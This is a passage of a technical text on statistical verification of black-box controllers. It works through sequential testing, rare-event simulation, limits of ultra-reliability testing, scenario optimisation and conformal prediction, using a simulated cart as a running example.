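A verifier who wants a decision, and can produce runs on demand, need not fix their number in advance. Younes and Simmons use Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two candidate risks after every run. Take 0.001 as acceptable and 0.01 as unacceptable, with a 1% chance of error either way. After n runs with K failures, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

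(0.01/0.001)ᴷ × (0.99/0.999)ⁿ⁻ᴷ.

The tester rejects the system when the ratio reaches 99 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/99. These thresholds are slightly approximate, but neither error rate can exceed 1/99, or 1.01%. Each clean run multiplies the ratio by about 0.991, so the tester accepts the system if the first 508 runs are all clean. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 10, which takes about 254 more clean runs to undo. The tester rejects the system if three of the first 258 runs fail.

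The sequential test needs about 670 runs on average for a system with a risk of 0.001. A fixed-size test with the same error rates would need about 1,160 runs and allow four failures. The sequential test is slowest for a system with a risk near 0.004, where it needs more than 1,000 runs on average and can give either answer. Younes and Simmons call the gap between the two candidates the indifference region, because the verifier accepts either answer for a system in that gap.

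The error rates measure how often the test misjudges a given system. They do not give the probability that an accepted system is bad, although Younes and Simmons state some of their guarantees that way. Suppose 1% of the controllers submitted for testing are good, with a risk of 0.001, and the rest are bad, with a risk of 0.01. The test accepts 99% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones, so half of all accepted controllers are bad.

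### Why peeking spoils a fixed-sample bound

Wald designed his thresholds for a tester who checks the results after every run. The Clopper–Pearson bound requires N to be fixed before the test, so it loses its stated confidence level if the tester keeps recomputing it and stops when the result is favorable. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes this kind of peeking as a well-known form of "p-hacking".

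Suppose the true risk is exactly 0.01, and a tester wants to claim at 99% confidence that it is lower. The bound permits the claim after 459 runs without failures, 662 runs with one, 838 with two or 1,001 with three. A tester who commits to 459 runs makes the false claim with probability 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1%. A tester who checks after every run and continues after a failure gets further chances at 662, 838 and 1,001 runs. Together, these chances give a 2.4% probability of a false claim by run 1,001, more than twice the permitted 1%. The probability keeps growing with more runs, and a tester who never gives up is certain to make the false claim eventually. Budde and colleagues found a similar problem in some tools that stop as soon as an interval is narrow enough. The interval's width depends on the observed failure rate, so unusually few failures early on can make the interval narrow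 enough to stop even though it excludes the true rate.

A confidence sequence removes the problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each number of runs, that all contain the true value at once with probability at least 1 − β. The tester can therefore stop after any run, even if the decision depends on the results so far. The simplest construction, which *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses for bounded quantities, divides β among the tester's looks at the results. If the look after run n gets β/(n(n + 1)), the shares add up to β, so the chance that any interval is wrong is at most β. With the exact binomial bound, this construction requires about 1,970 clean runs, instead of 459, to support an upper bound of 0.01 on the risk.

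A better construction uses the same fact as the stochastic barrier certificate: a non-negative quantity that cannot grow on average is unlikely ever to become large. *Universal Inference* (2019) traces the validity of such sequences to this fact. For each candidate risk p, the tester takes the likelihood of the outcomes, averaged over all possible risks, and divides it by their likelihood under p. This ratio starts at 1. If p is the true risk, the ratio's expected value stays at 1, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/β is at most β. The tester discards every p whose ratio has reached 1/β. This reduces the number of clean runs needed to about 1,160. A tester who cannot do that many can commit in advance to checking the results only a few times, or follow the two-step method that Budde and colleagues describe, which uses part of β to make a rough estimate and then fixes the number of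 further runs from it.

### Simulating rare failures

Plain simulation needs about 100/p runs to estimate a failure probability p with a standard error of 10% of p. The cart, started on the line, has a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of being at 2 or beyond on the right at step 100, so estimating that probability by counting would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ runs.

Importance sampling changes the distribution of the jolts so that failures are common, then weights the runs to correct for the change. Suppose the simulator adds an average push of 0.38 to the last jolt and 0.342 to the one before, with each earlier push a tenth smaller than the next. The final offset then averages 2, and half the runs fail. Each failing run is weighted by the likelihood of its jolts under the original distribution divided by their likelihood under the new one, which here equals exp(38 − 38x), where x is the final offset.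 The average weight, counting runs that do not fail as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the true failure probability, and about 1,000 runs reduce the standard error to 10% of that probability.

These pushes came from the cart's equation, and poorly chosen ones can ruin the estimate. A tester might instead push every jolt by 0.2, which also makes the cart settle around 2. If the weight covers all hundred jolts, a typical run has a weight of about e⁻²⁰⁰, and the correct average depends on extremely rare runs with far larger weights. A thousand runs would usually give an estimate below 10⁻⁵⁰. Budde and colleagues give a milder example, in which all of a system's average reward comes from a rare path. With 500 runs, a nominal 95% interval based on the normal distribution contained the true average only about 39% of the time.

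The good choice of pushes sends the cart to the right, so it almost never produces a failure on the left, even though failures there are just as probable. A tester who used it to estimate failures on both sides would get half the true value, with a small spread that hides the error. On a system with several ways to fail, the tester could miss the most likely one entirely. A sound interval also needs an upper limit on the weights. In the good example, no failing run has a weight above e⁻³⁸, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, but such a limit is rarely available for a black box. Importance sampling also requires control over the random inputs and knowledge of their distribution, so it cannot be used on recorded logs.

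Importance splitting does not change the noise distribution. The tester sets intermediate levels, say |x| = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and saves the state of every run that reaches the first. New runs start from these states with fresh noise, and the process repeats at each level. The product of the success rates estimates the failure probability. If one run in ten succeeds at each of sixteen stages, the estimate is 10⁻¹⁶. In the ideal case, 10,000 restarts per stage, or 160,000 partial runs in total, give a relative standard error of about 12%.

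Splitting needs a simulator that can save and restore its full state, and levels that lead towards failure. It does not help detect the software fault that sends the cart straight off the line from starts near 0.2, because those runs pass through no intermediate levels of danger. If the closed loop is deterministic, every restart repeats the same run. Many late-stage runs may also branch from a few early ones and share whatever was unusual about them, so the late-stage runs are not independent and a binomial interval would be too narrow.

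### Choices without a probability

All of these methods assume that every uncertain event has a probability, even if nobody knows it, but some choices have none. For example, a person walking beside the cart may nudge it left, right or not at all, and the verifier may have no basis for saying how often they do each. The failure probability then depends on the person's strategy, meaning the rule by which they choose in each state, so a cautious verifier wants to bound the risk for the worst strategy.

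D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that many tools avoid the question by choosing at random with equal probabilities. This can hide a serious failure. If failure requires one particular sequence of 20 left-or-right nudges, random choices produce it about once in a million runs, but someone who knows the sequence can cause it every time.

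Lightweight strategy sampling tries many fixed strategies instead. A table of choices for every state would be too large to store, so a 32-bit integer represents each strategy. In each state, the simulator feeds this integer and the state into a hash function, and the output selects the action. The output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The tester draws many integers at random and runs statistical model checking on each. Testing 1,000 strategies gives 1,000 chances of error, so each test needs a confidence of 1 − β/1,000. For a risk of 0.001 at an overall confidence of 99%, this raises the number of clean runs per strategy from 4,603 to 11,508.

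The worst strategy found gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk but not an upper bound, because the sample may have missed a worse strategy. D'Argenio and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation of the approach. In the example with 20 nudges, there are about a million possible sequences, so a sample of 1,000 strategies has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including the fatal one. Strategy sampling suits a designer who needs to find only one good control strategy, but it can't support a claim that a system is safe against an unpredictable person, because that claim requires an upper bound.

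### The limits of testing

Civil aviation requires critical systems to fail less than about once in 10⁹ hours. Showing this at 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 525,000 years. Two papers from 1993 argued that no use of test data, however clever, would solve this problem.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. If the system just meets this requirement, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce a failure. They also examined ways around this problem, such as fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008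 per input as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Testing faster than real time helps with a system that receives one input a month, but it helps much less with a flight controller, which receives ten or more a second.

Redundancy would make system failures much rarer if separately written programs failed independently. If three such programs vote, and each fails once in a million inputs, two would fail together only about three times in 10¹². But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would allow. To show that coincident failures are rare enough in a particular system, a tester would have to observe it for as long as a system without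 redundancy.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it from the test. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of that rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing survives a further t hours with probability t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. An observer who wants a median of 10⁹ hours to the next failure must therefore have seen 10⁹ hours without one, or have been nearly convinced before testing that the system was that reliable.

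A prior belief that strong is hard to justify. If a development method has produced ten ultra-reliable products in ten attempts, the same kind of reasoning gives only an 11/12 probability that the next product will be ultra-reliable too. Mathematical proofs help, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof can contain errors and that it applies to a formal description rather than the real product. They found that combining several kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but the claims are still not strong enough.

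Littlewood and Strigini later objected to a common reading of their paper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they say that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit such as 10⁻⁴, and that what testing can support depends on the system and the budget. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt is now whether the simulated environment is faithful and whether the program that judges each outcome can recognise a failure.

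They also recommend treating careful development and proof as evidence that the software may have no faults at all, rather than as evidence of a particular failure rate. Suppose an assessor has good grounds to be 90% sure that a controller never fails, and otherwise assumes the least favourable failure rate. After N clean runs, the chance that the next one fails is at most about 0.04/N. Lowering this bound to 10⁻⁹ takes about 40 million clean runs, compared with a billion for the ignorant observer. This is a simple case of conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend and assumes the worst case for everything else.

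*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies the approach to self-driving cars. It concedes that the approach does not fully solve the problem of ultra-high reliability, but says it gives enough confidence when requirements are less extreme. A valid barrier certificate could supply the 90% if the assessor also trusts the model, but a good record in training could not. The test runs must also all use the same version of the software, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes, so the count of runs restarts at zero when the controller is retrained.

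Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, questions the reliability requirement. If an independent safeguard catches 999 out of every 1,000 dangerous software failures, the software can fail a thousand times as often for the same number of accidents. The safeguard's reliability also needs evidence, but an ordinary test can demonstrate 0.999.

Another way to estimate small failure probabilities from modest samples is to assume the shape of a distribution. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators set an acceptable failure probability for AI systems and certify them with a method named RoMA. It slightly alters an input many times and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. It then checks that these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary, and calculates the failure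 probability from the fitted curve. They report that its results came within 1% of exact calculations on networks of 300 neurons. This is good evidence that the method works for ordinary probabilities, but it does not test the estimates in the far tail, and they acknowledge that the normal assumption does not hold everywhere.

The cart shows how much can depend on that assumption. A normal curve fitted to its recorded offsets would put the risk below 10⁻¹⁵, which happens to be right. Suppose instead that one jolt in a million is a kick of size 3. The true risk would then be about 10⁻⁴ per run, but a log of 1,000 runs, with 100,000 jolts, would have a 90% chance of containing no kick, so the fitted curve would usually be the same. Observing no failures in the same 1,000 runs gives an upper bound of 0.0046 on the risk per run at 99% confidence, which is true with or without the kicks.

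## Scenario optimisation: guarantees for solutions fitted to samples

Counting failures gives sound evidence because the verifier defines failure before seeing any runs. Suppose the verifier instead wants to know how far the cart strays from the line. They record the peak of each run, which is the largest |x| in its hundred steps, and after 1,000 runs they report the smallest level r that covers every peak. No run exceeds r, but this would be true for any data because the verifier chose r to fit the runs. The zero-failure bound therefore does not apply to these runs without a further argument.

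If the verifier went further and declared that the only normal peaks were the 1,000 on record, every recorded run would fit the description, but practically no new run would, because its peak would differ somewhere in the decimals. As Garatti and Campi (2026) explain in *Learning by Compression*, a fitted solution is harder to assess than a fixed event because the set of cases in which it fails depends on the solution, and therefore on the data.

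Scenario optimisation lets the verifier use every run both to fit the solution and to test it, provided that only a few of the runs determine the solution. If the verifier instead fitted the solution to some of the runs and tested it on the rest, neither step would use all the data.

### Replacing infinitely many constraints by N

Finding r is a small case of a general problem:

minimise c(θ) subject to g(θ, ω) ≤ 0 for every ω.

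θ is the d numbers that the verifier chooses, c(θ) is the quantity to be minimised, and ω is one realisation of everything uncertain. For the cart, θ and c(θ) are both r, ω is a starting offset and a hundred jolts, and g is the peak of the resulting run minus r. This problem has infinitely many constraints. If the jolts are normally distributed, it also has no solution, because for any r, some possible run has a peak above r.

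*Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) studies a randomised version that a computer can solve. The verifier draws N independent scenarios and imposes only their N constraints. The risk of the solution is the probability that it violates the constraint of a new scenario.

The theory requires the cost to be a convex function of θ and, for each scenario, the set of θ values that satisfy the constraint to be convex. It does not restrict how g depends on ω. The closed loop can therefore contain a neural network, abrupt switching or code that nobody has inspected, because the optimisation uses only the recorded runs.

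### Support constraints

A support constraint is a sampled constraint whose removal would change the solution. The cart problem has one, from the run with the highest peak, because removing any other run leaves r unchanged. With two variables and linear constraints, the solution typically lies at a corner where two constraint lines meet, and those two constraints are the support constraints.

A convex problem in d variables has at most d support constraints, however many scenarios the verifier draws. This follows from Helly's theorem. If every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions have a point in common, then all the sets in the collection have a point in common.

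Suppose a problem with a unique solution had d + 1 support constraints. Removing any one of them would allow a solution with a lower cost. Let c′ be the highest of these d + 1 lower costs, and add to the N constraint sets one more convex set, the points with cost at most c′. These N + 1 sets have no point in common, because such a point would satisfy every constraint and have a lower cost than the optimum. By Helly's theorem, some d + 1 of the sets have no point in common. The cost set must be among them, since the N constraint sets do share a point, so the group contains only d constraints and leaves out at least one support constraint. But the solution without that support constraint satisfies all the other constraints and has cost at most c′, so it lies in every set of the group. This contradiction shows that there are at most d support constraints.

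### The scenario theorem

The central result comes from Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*. If V is the risk of the solution fitted to N scenarios, then

Pᴺ{ V > ε } ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, d − 1.

The right-hand side is the Clopper–Pearson sum for d − 1 failures. A solution with d fitted variables that satisfies all its N samples therefore gets the same bound as a fixed test with d − 1 failures in N runs. Each extra variable loosens the bound as much as one more observed failure would.

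For the cart, d = 1 and the sum reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, which can be proved directly. Let q be the level that a fraction ε of all runs exceed. The risk of r is greater than ε only if r is below q, which requires all N peaks to be below q, and this has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. With N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵, the risk is at most 0.0114, the same as the zero-failure binomial bound. In a typical sample r is about 1, so the verifier can conclude with confidence 0.99999, without knowing the cart's equation, that at most 1.14% of runs go further than about 1 from the line. The same number bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe set at 2, so fitting r gives as tight a bound on that probability as the zero-failure test and also shows how far r is from the unsafe set.

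In the general proof, Campi and Garatti start with fully supported problems, in which exactly d constraints support the solution. Take any number m ≥ d of scenarios. There are C(m, d) ways to choose which d of them support the solution, all equally likely because the scenarios are independent and identically distributed. A particular group of d supports the solution if the other m − d scenarios all satisfy the solution fitted to that group alone. If this solution has risk α, they do so with probability (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ. The probabilities of the C(m, d) groups add up to 1, so the distribution F of α satisfies

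C(m, d) ∫ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ dF(α) = 1 for every m ≥ d, with α running from 0 to 1.

The only distribution that satisfies all these equations is F(α) = αᵈ. For the cart, the risk of a level fitted to a single run is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. To find the probability that V exceeds ε with N scenarios, Campi and Garatti integrate from ε instead of 0 and set m = N. Repeated integration by parts turns the integral into the binomial sum, so the theorem holds with equality for fully supported problems.

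Other convex problems can have fewer than d support constraints. Campi and Garatti handle these by enlarging the solution to a ball that touches d constraints and shifting the constraints slightly at random to remove ties. The ball violates at least as many constraints as its centre, so the sum becomes an upper bound. This bound still holds as the shifts shrink to zero. If several solutions are optimal, the verifier needs a fixed rule for choosing one, such as taking the closest to the origin.

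### How many runs it takes

To plan a test, the verifier chooses ε and β and finds the smallest N for which the sum is at most β. For ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁵ and d = 10, N is 2,942 scenarios. An earlier bound required 8,675 for the same values.

A rougher rule avoids the numerical search. By Chernoff's inequality, a binomial count with mean Nε is at most d with probability no greater than exp(−(Nε − d)²/(2Nε)). This is at most β whenever

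N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

which gives 4,303 in the same example. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of fitted variables, so a hundred variables would need 22,303 by this rule. The number of state variables matters only if a larger state requires more fitted variables.

Splitting the data gives a looser bound in this example. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) show in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* that the average risk is at most d/(N + 1) when the verifier discards no samples, with equality for fully supported problems. Suppose the verifier fits the ten variables of such a problem to 1,796 of the 2,942 runs and keeps the other 1,146 for testing. The average risk is then 10/1,797, or 0.56%, so about six test runs would violate the solution. The exact binomial bound for six failures in 1,146 runs is about 2.1% at the same confidence, compared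 with 1% from the scenario theorem.

The theorem applies to one optimisation problem, chosen before the verifier sees the data. A verifier who tries five kinds of model on the same runs and keeps the best should use β/5 for each. Repeatedly changing the model in response to the results breaks the guarantee, and no simple correction restores it, so fresh test runs are safer in that case.

### Discarding samples

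A single extreme run can determine the solution. If a gust pushes the cart to 1.9 in one of the 1,000 runs, r has to be 1.9 even if every other peak is below 1. The verifier may prefer to drop such runs and accept a higher risk, but choosing which runs to drop after seeing them also fits the solution to the data.

Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, give a bound that allows for this choice. If the verifier discards k of the N samples, the probability that the risk exceeds ε is at most

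C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, k + d − 1.

When d = 1, the factor in front is 1, and the bound is the binomial bound for k failures. Dropping the ten highest of the cart's 1,000 peaks lowers r from about 1 to about 0.85 and raises the risk bound from 1.14% to 3.1%. The discarded runs still count in the bound, because a run that entered the unsafe set is a failure even if the verifier leaves it out of the fit.

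The factor in front loosens the bound more as the number of variables grows. For d = 10 and k = 10 it is 92,378, and with 2,942 samples it contributes to a rise in the risk bound from 1.0% to 2.1%. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2023), in *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints*, observed that the existing bound is not tight and analysed a more restrictive way of discarding. The verifier solves the problem, removes the constraints that determine the solution, and repeats both steps until enough samples are gone. In the version that O'Sullivan and colleagues state for fully supported problems, each round removes exactly d samples and the factor disappears, so the risk bound in the example is 1.5%. However, the verifier no longer decides which samples to drop.

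### Counting the samples that matter

The scenario theorem's risk bound depends on the number of variables, d, even if far fewer than d samples end up supporting the solution. Campi and Garatti (2018), in *Wait and judge*, proposed solving the problem first, counting the support constraints, and then calculating the risk from that count. They found that observing k support constraints in a problem with more than k variables allows nearly the same conclusions as starting with a problem that has only k variables.

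This change also makes it possible to handle non-convex problems. Helly's theorem fails for these problems, so nothing limits the number of support constraints in advance, but the verifier can still look for a compression set, a subset of the samples from which the algorithm returns the same result as from all of them. Campi and Garatti (2023) built a general theory on this idea in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*. Its main condition, called preference, is that if the algorithm selects a subset T from the full data, it must also select T from any smaller collection that contains T. The cart satisfies this condition because the run with the highest peak remains the highest when the verifier deletes some of the others.

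A second condition links compression to failure: any new sample that violates the solution must change the compression set when the verifier adds it to that set. This holds automatically if the algorithm always satisfies all its training samples and its result can be rebuilt from the compression set alone. Under both conditions, a solution with a compression set of size k < N has, with confidence 1 − β, a risk of at most the value of ε that solves

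C(N, k)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = (β/N) × Σ C(m, k)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over m = k, …, N − 1.

If k = N, the bound is 1, so the data give no guarantee. This is the case for the verifier who memorised 1,000 peaks, because every run is needed to rebuild the list.

The following bounds are for β = 10⁻⁵. The middle column uses the scenario theorem and the last one uses the compression bound.

| Fitted problem | Bound from d, fixed in advance | Bound from k, counted afterwards |
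|---|---|---|
| Cart, N = 1,000, d = 1, k = 1 | 1.14% | 1.71% |
| N = 2,942, d = 10, k = 10 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| N = 2,942, d = 100, k = 10 | 5.0% | 1.2% |

Counting afterwards how many samples matter gives a slightly weaker bound when the verifier already knew that only a few could, because the bound has to be valid for every possible count k at once. It gives a much stronger bound when a model has many coefficients and the data constrain it at only a few points.

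The solution can violate some samples. Campi and Garatti show that the verifier can add the violated samples to the compression set and use the total as k. If eight samples determine a solution and it violates three others, then k = 11. Garatti and Campi prove that, at any confidence above one half, every valid risk bound based on k must be at least k/N plus some margin. A network that needs 300 of its 1,000 training runs therefore cannot get a bound below 30% this way, however well it would perform on new runs.

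Until recently, it was not known how large the margin must be. In the 2023 theory, it shrinks in proportion to √(ln N/N) in the worst case. Garatti and Campi have now proved that a margin proportional to 1/√N is possible, the same rate as for estimating the probability of a fixed event. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) prove in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* that the 2023 bound cannot be improved if preference is the only assumption. The two results are compatible because a bound can be lower for some values of k if it is higher for others.

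Paccagnan and Tirlea's proof also shows how easy these bounds are to misread. They construct a distribution and an algorithm for which the compression set usually contains all N samples, so the bound is 1 and trivially true. With total probability just under β, the compression set is smaller, and in every such case the true risk is slightly above the bound. The guarantee still holds, because the bound is wrong with probability at most β over all draws of the data. But a verifier who saw k = 3 and trusted the corresponding bound would certainly be wrong. In *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*, Garatti and Campi prove more generally that the data alone cannot justify a probabilistic claim about the risk given the observed k, but that a mild prior assumption about how k is distributed is enough to justify strong claims. The constructed example is artificial, and ordinary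 fitting problems are unlikely to behave like it, but that is a judgement about the problem and does not follow from the theorem.

Ordinary neural network training has no obvious compression set, because every sample influences the weights a little. Pick-to-Learn constructs one by training on as few samples as possible. Paccagnan and Tirlea describe the procedure as turning any learning algorithm into one with the preference property. It starts from an initial network, finds the sample on which the network does worst, adds it to the training set and retrains. It stops when the network meets the requirement on every sample it has not trained on. The training set is then the compression set. The verifier has to retrain the network many times, and the guarantee is useful only if the procedure stops after adding few samples. Rickard and colleagues compute a compression set during training for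 neural certificates fitted to recorded trajectories, which is also a non-convex problem.

### Sampled reachable sets

The reachable set of a system contains all the states it can reach from its permitted initial states. Computing it exactly requires a model, but scenario optimisation can fit a simple shape that contains nearly all of it. Campi and Garatti's 2008 paper has a suitable example, although they present it as a problem about points in a plane. They draw 1,650 points from an unknown distribution and find the smallest disc that contains them all. The disc has three variables, two for its centre and one for its radius. By the theorem, it contains at least 99% of the probability with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵. The earlier bound on the probability of error is 48.4, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

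If each point is the final position of a vehicle in one run, the disc is an estimate of where the vehicle can end up. To cover the whole run, the verifier requires the disc to contain every position along it. Each run still adds one convex constraint, so 1,650 runs are enough for any horizon. If the disc does not touch the unsafe set, the probability that a run enters the unsafe set is at most 1%.

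Counting alone would support that last conclusion after 1,146 clean runs. The other 504 runs are needed for a guarantee that does not depend on the unsafe set. If the operator later puts up a wall outside the disc, the verifier can immediately conclude that at most 1% of runs would hit it, provided the wall does not change how the vehicle moves. A tester who had counted entries into a particular unsafe set could not change that set after seeing the data without risking the same fitting problem.

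The shape plays a similar role to the template of a barrier certificate. A vehicle that drives around a pillar never touches it, but the smallest disc around its path may well contain the pillar, which makes the check inconclusive. More flexible shapes fit better but require more runs. An ellipsoid in n dimensions has n variables for its centre and n(n + 1)/2 for its shape, a total of 5 in the plane, 65 in ten dimensions and 1,325 in fifty. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, the rough rule gives 15,303 runs in ten dimensions and 267,303 in fifty. A ball in fifty dimensions needs only 12,503 runs, but it is likely to be far too large in most directions.

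### PAC model checking with a learned surrogate

A reachable set does not show which initial states lead to which reached states. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*, keep this information by learning a surrogate, a simple formula that approximates the black box's behaviour, and an interval around it. They compute both by scenario optimisation, which in their method reduces to a linear program. With a stated confidence, the probability that the black box leaves this interval is at most ε. The verifier can then check the surrogate for safety by ordinary analysis.

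As a small example, the verifier plots the cart's offset after ten steps against its starting offset x(0) for 1,650 runs. It then finds the line a + b·x(0) that minimises h, the largest vertical distance from the line to any point. This is a linear program with three variables, a, b and h. Campi and Garatti use the same construction, a strip of minimal vertical width, as their example of a fully supported problem, so the risk is at most 1% with a confidence of almost exactly 1 − 10⁻⁵. For the cart, h is about 0.7. Checking the two ends of the line shows that the strip stays well inside ±2 for every start between −0.2 and 0.2.

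That last check covers every start, as a barrier certificate does, but only for the surrogate. The black box itself has just the 1% guarantee. The software fault described earlier, which sends the cart off the line from starts between 0.199 and 0.2, affects one run in 400. A sample of 1,650 runs would contain about four such failures, and h would have to grow until the strip covered them, so the check would fail. If the verifier discarded these four runs as outliers, the strip would be narrow again and the risk bound would rise only to about 1.7%. This bound would be correct, but the surrogate would now show starts between 0.199 and 0.2 as safe, although the cart always fails from them. The surrogate is therefore reliable for most runs, but not for identifying which starts are safe.

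The fitted formula can still be more useful than a single failure count, since the verifier can use it to check other unsafe sets or other orders of events without running the system again. The number of runs needed to fit it depends on how many coefficients it has. A general cubic polynomial in ten state variables and time has 364 coefficients. With one more variable for the error, the rough rule gives 75,303 runs for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵. Those runs cover only one predicted quantity, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Counting the samples that determine the fit can lower this number, but the verifier learns by how much only after collecting the runs.

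## Conformal prediction: bounds from calibration runs

Conformal prediction divides the runs to avoid certifying many fitted coefficients. The verifier fits a model of any kind to some of the runs and uses the rest, the calibration runs, to set a single bound on how badly the next run can go. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, 1,146 calibration runs are enough, however many coefficients the model has. The verifier still needs training runs, and a badly fitted model gives a bound that is valid but too wide to be useful.

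### From scores to a bound

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the standard procedure, called split conformal prediction. Applied to a controller, it has four steps:

1. Choose a score, a rule that turns each run into one number, with higher numbers for worse runs. The rule may depend on the training runs but not on the calibration runs.
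2. Record n calibration runs and compute their scores.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and let q be the one in position m = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the acceptable miss rate.
4. Claim that the next run will score at most q.

For the cart, the score can be the negative of the smallest distance to the unsafe set during the run, so that closer approaches score higher. With 1,000 calibration runs and α = 1/1,001, m is 1,000 and q is the largest score. In a typical batch q is about −1, so the claim is that the next run will stay at least about 1 away from the unsafe set. A smaller α would require the 1,001st of 1,000 scores, so the procedure would give no bound.

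The proof requires the calibration runs and the next run to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. It assumes nothing else about the system or the distribution of the scores. If no two scores are equal, the next run's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds q only if at least m calibration scores lie below it, which puts it in one of the top n + 1 − m places. The probability of a miss is therefore (n + 1 − m)/(n + 1), which is at most α. Ties can only make a miss less likely. The proof would fail if the verifier had used the calibration runs to design the score, because those runs would then no longer be interchangeable with the next one.

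Any score gives a valid bound, but Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in practice. Suppose the verifier predicts that the cart will follow 0.9ᵏx(0) and scores each run by its largest prediction error. The resulting band is about ±1 around the prediction at every step, although the cart is almost never more than 0.3 away after one step. If the verifier first divides each error by the typical error at that step, estimated from the training runs, the band starts at about ±0.45 and widens to about ±1. Both bands have the same guarantee of covering the whole run.

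Even if the band is narrow, the system may be able to leave it. As *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out, a conformal set contains a new sample with the stated probability but need not be close to the full reachable set. If no jolt could exceed 0.19, a long series of jolts in one direction could still push the cart almost to 1.9, much farther than it is likely to go in a thousand ordinary runs.

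### The average guarantee and the guarantee for one calibration set

The miss rate of 1/1,001 is an average over all the calibration sets the verifier might have drawn. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. A particular set can happen to contain 1,000 mild runs, which makes the bound too low.

If the runs are independent, the verifier can calculate how often this happens. When q is the largest of n scores, its miss rate exceeds ε with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, as with the highest of the cart's peaks. With 1,000 runs, the miss rate exceeds its average of 1/1,001 for 37% of calibration sets, but exceeds 0.0114 for one set in 100,000. The bound at confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵ is therefore 0.0114, more than eleven times the average. This is called a calibration-conditional or training-conditional guarantee.

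For a bound q with r calibration scores above it, the probability that the miss rate exceeds ε is at most the Clopper–Pearson sum for r failures in n runs. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.01, q is the 991st smallest score, so r = 9. The average miss rate is just under 1%, but the bound at confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵ is about 2.9%. A verifier who needs that confidence should use the sum to choose r instead of setting α. With 1,000 runs, no value of r gives a bound of 1% at that confidence, because even r = 0 gives 1.14%.

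The average suits a factory that calibrates thousands of carts separately and runs each one once, since lucky and unlucky calibrations balance out. If the factory calibrates one controller and uses it for a million runs, an unlucky calibration affects every run, so the operator needs the bound that holds with confidence 1 − β.

That second bound requires more than exchangeability. Suppose a verifier has 1,001 logged runs, sets one aside at random as the "next" run and calibrates on the others. The average guarantee holds, because the run set aside has the highest score with probability 1/1,001. But given the calibration set, only one run is left, so the miss rate is either 0 or 1. It is 1 with probability 1/1,001, about a hundred times the allowed probability β = 10⁻⁵. Both guarantees can also fail if conditions change after calibration, such as when the cart's wheels wear down, and the verifier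 doesn't correct for the change.

### Ranking as a scenario program

The scenario theorem gave the same 0.0114 for the cart's peaks. O'Sullivan and colleagues explain the match by writing the ranking step as an optimisation problem, in which one discards the r highest calibration scores and finds the smallest q that is at least as large as all the rest. This is a scenario program with one variable and r discarded constraints.

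Every discarded score lies above the final q, so the scenario bounds hold with equality when the scores are independent and have no ties. These bounds, an average miss rate of (r + 1)/(n + 1) and the Clopper–Pearson sum, are the two conformal guarantees. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) also writes conformal prediction as a scenario program with the quantile as its variable. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses scenario theory to calibrate several variables instead of a single threshold.

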